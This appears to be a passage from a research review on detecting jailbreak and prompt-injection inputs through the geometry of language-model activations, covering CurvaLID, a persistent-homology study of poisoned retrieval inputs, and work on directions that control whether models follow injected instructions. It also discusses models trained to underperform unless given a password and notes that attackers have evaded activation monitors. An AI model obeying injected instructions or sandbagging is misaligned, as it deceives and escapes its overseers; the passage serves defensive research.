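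The main test of CurvaLID used 1,200 benign prompts, 300 each from Orca, MMLU, AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. The 1,319 adversarial prompts came from SAP and DAN, which are written jailbreaks; MathAttack, which alters maths problems so that models get them wrong; and GCG. CurvaLID detected all the adversarial prompts and accepted 98.4% of the benign ones. It also detected an average of 99.6% of prompts across six other kinds of attack and 99.3% of harmful prompts across nine languages.

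These rates are high, but some of the tests were easy. The team added the same universal GCG suffix to 349 requests, so a detector could catch them all by learning that suffix. Also, if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 17 would be real at a false-alarm rate of 1.6%.

Most of the detector's accuracy came from PromptLID, which reached 95.8% overall on its own, compared with 99.2% for the full detector. The results for TextCurv alone are hard to interpret because the printed figures conflict. With both convolutional layers, the table lists an accuracy of 96.0% on benign prompts and 88.4% on adversarial prompts, but 77.7% overall. The overall accuracy must lie between the other two.

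Adversarial prompts may have high PromptLID because the convolutional network was not trained on them. It learned to sort four benign collections, which probably pulled each one into a compact group, but this training did nothing to place attack prompts near any of those groups. The earlier formula for a point above a flat sheet implies that moving a prompt away from the benign ones by about twice the radius of the patch that contains its neighbours would raise LID from 3.5 to 19.5.

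Two of the team's experiments fit this explanation. When they replaced the final classifier with standard outlier detectors trained without any attacks, the detectors caught 84% and 90% of adversarial prompts. When they trained CurvaLID on only two of the benign collections, the false alarm rate on the other two rose from under 2% to 3.7% for AlpacaEval and 8.1% for TruthfulQA. Most of the unfamiliar benign prompts still passed, so novelty alone doesn't explain the results. Measuring the average PromptLID of those prompts would test the explanation more directly.

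The network can also detect length, because a short prompt is mostly padding. Yung and colleagues removed benign prompts shorter than 106 characters and found almost the same accuracy. But 106 characters is only about 20 words, and written jailbreaks are often far longer.

They had first tried a token cloud, which failed to separate benign from adversarial prompts. They computed the LID of each word among the other words of its prompt, and the averages were around 10 for most collections of either kind. The nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and words such as "the". Removing these made the estimates steadier but still didn't separate the groups. A single dimension for the whole cloud mainly reflected prompt length, with a correlation of 0.92. Viswanathan and colleagues may have succeeded with token clouds because they used much longer prompts and a profile across layers, but a correlation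 this strong is a good reason to match prompt lengths exactly.

Because the detector uses a separate network, it can screen inputs to any chatbot, including one whose activations are secret. However, it can't show what an attack does inside the chatbot, because it doesn't read the chatbot's activations.

### Topological compression

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, studied the attacked models' activations but measured their shape instead of their dimension. They used persistent homology, which records the clusters and loops that appear in a cloud of points as one connects points over increasing distances.

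Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 start as four separate clusters. When the connecting distance reaches 1, the sides connect, leaving one cluster and one loop. At 1.41, the diagonals connect too, triangles fill the square, and the loop disappears. The loop has a "birth" at 1, a "death" at 1.41 and a lifetime of 0.41. A real point cloud has many such features, and their births and deaths summarise its shape at every scale.

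Fay and colleagues used last-token activations from six models: Phi-3 mini and medium, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B. Each of the more than 62,000 inputs combined a user's request with a retrieved text, which in "poisoned" inputs contained an attacker's hidden instruction. Activations from poisoned inputs lay farther apart than those from clean inputs and formed fewer loops, which appeared at larger distances and usually lasted longer. The researchers call this pattern topological compression.

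In layer 16 of Mistral, for example, clean samples had about 155 more loops than poisoned ones. Exceptions include the last layer of Phi-3 mini, where poisoned samples had 136 more loops than clean ones, and the larger Llama, where the group with more loops varied from layer to layer.

They also studied models they had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Llama 3 8B mostly showed the same pattern, with loops appearing at larger distances when the model was underperforming. In Mistral, the pattern held in the early layers but reversed in the later ones, so it is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests.

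A classifier separated clean from poisoned data perfectly in every model, but it classified samples of 4,096 activations rather than single prompts. Each sample was all clean or all poisoned, and the team reduced it to a few dozen statistics. Averaging over so many prompts makes even a slight difference easy to detect. If some quantity differed between the groups by a tenth of a standard deviation, the best threshold would classify single prompts with 52% accuracy and averages of 4,096 independent prompts with 99.9% accuracy.

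The test samples also shared many activations with the training samples. The team drew 64 samples per group, or about 262,000 activations, so each input must have appeared at least four times on average. Smaller samples also worked, and 100 activations per sample were enough in the later layers of Mistral, but a monitor usually has to classify one prompt at a time.

In Mistral, linear discriminant analysis classified single activations with 99.5% accuracy at layer 1 and 100% at the other four layers tested. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes separate the groups well, and they offer persistent homology mainly as a way to describe how the groups differ.

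A persistent homology description of births and deaths is not an estimate of dimension. Doubling the distances between all points doubles every birth and death but leaves the dimension unchanged. The number of loops doesn't give the dimension either. A circle is one-dimensional and has one large loop, while a filled disc is two-dimensional and has none.

The study's closest measure to dimension is the local dispersion ratio. It is computed by applying PCA to the 30 nearest neighbours of a point and dividing the variance outside the main direction by the variance along it. If the variance is spread equally over m directions, the ratio is m − 1. Each point was the change in the last token's activation relative to a baseline run.

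In the early layers, clean inputs had the higher ratio. Around layer 16, injected instructions that the model carried out or ignored often had a higher ratio than clean inputs, while those it refused had a lower one. Fay and colleagues suggest that the model uses extra capacity for instructions it elaborates on. But the ratio also rose for instructions that the model ignored, so processing a second instruction may be enough to raise it. The researchers chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest gap between clean and poisoned inputs, so their results probably exaggerate the gap.

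Topological compression also appeared in a collection that includes injections written to evade an activation-based detector. But attackers have evaded other activation-based monitors, so high accuracy on fixed collections doesn't show that a monitor is secure.

### Do attack prompts have a higher dimension?

Adversarial text doesn't generally produce higher-dimensional activations. Of the three studies, only CurvaLID clearly found higher dimension for adversarial prompts, and it measured each prompt relative to other prompts in an outside network. In the language models themselves, Viswanathan and colleagues found a difference in dimension within single prompts, but its direction is unknown. Fay and colleagues found local differences across prompts, whose direction depended on the layer and the model's response. The shuffling experiments suggest that even a single attack could have opposite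 effects on dimension within a prompt and across prompts.

A better comparison would place two instructions of equal length and on similar topics, one harmless and one from an attacker, in the same document. Researchers could then estimate the dimension of both activation clouds at every layer and report which is higher. No study from 2026 appears to have done this.

Recent studies have instead tested whether attacks are visible in activations. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) separated jailbreaks from benign prompts in several families of models. In Mamba, which, unlike a transformer, does not use attention, the separation appeared in early layers and increased with depth. Groups that are easy to separate can still have the same dimension, as two parallel sheets do.

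*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) measured how many directions control whether a model follows an injected instruction. In Qwen3-4B, replacing all 2,560 numbers of an activation flipped the model's behaviour in 90.5% of cases, and changing only the top eight principal directions flipped it in 81.0%. In a related test, eight learned directions succeeded in 85.7% of cases and eight random ones in 38.1%. Eight directions also gave about 90% of the full effect in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. This low dimension resembles that of the seven-dimensional subspace that accounted for much of an attack's effect on images. A few directions can determine whether an attack works, even if the activations of attack prompts vary in many more.
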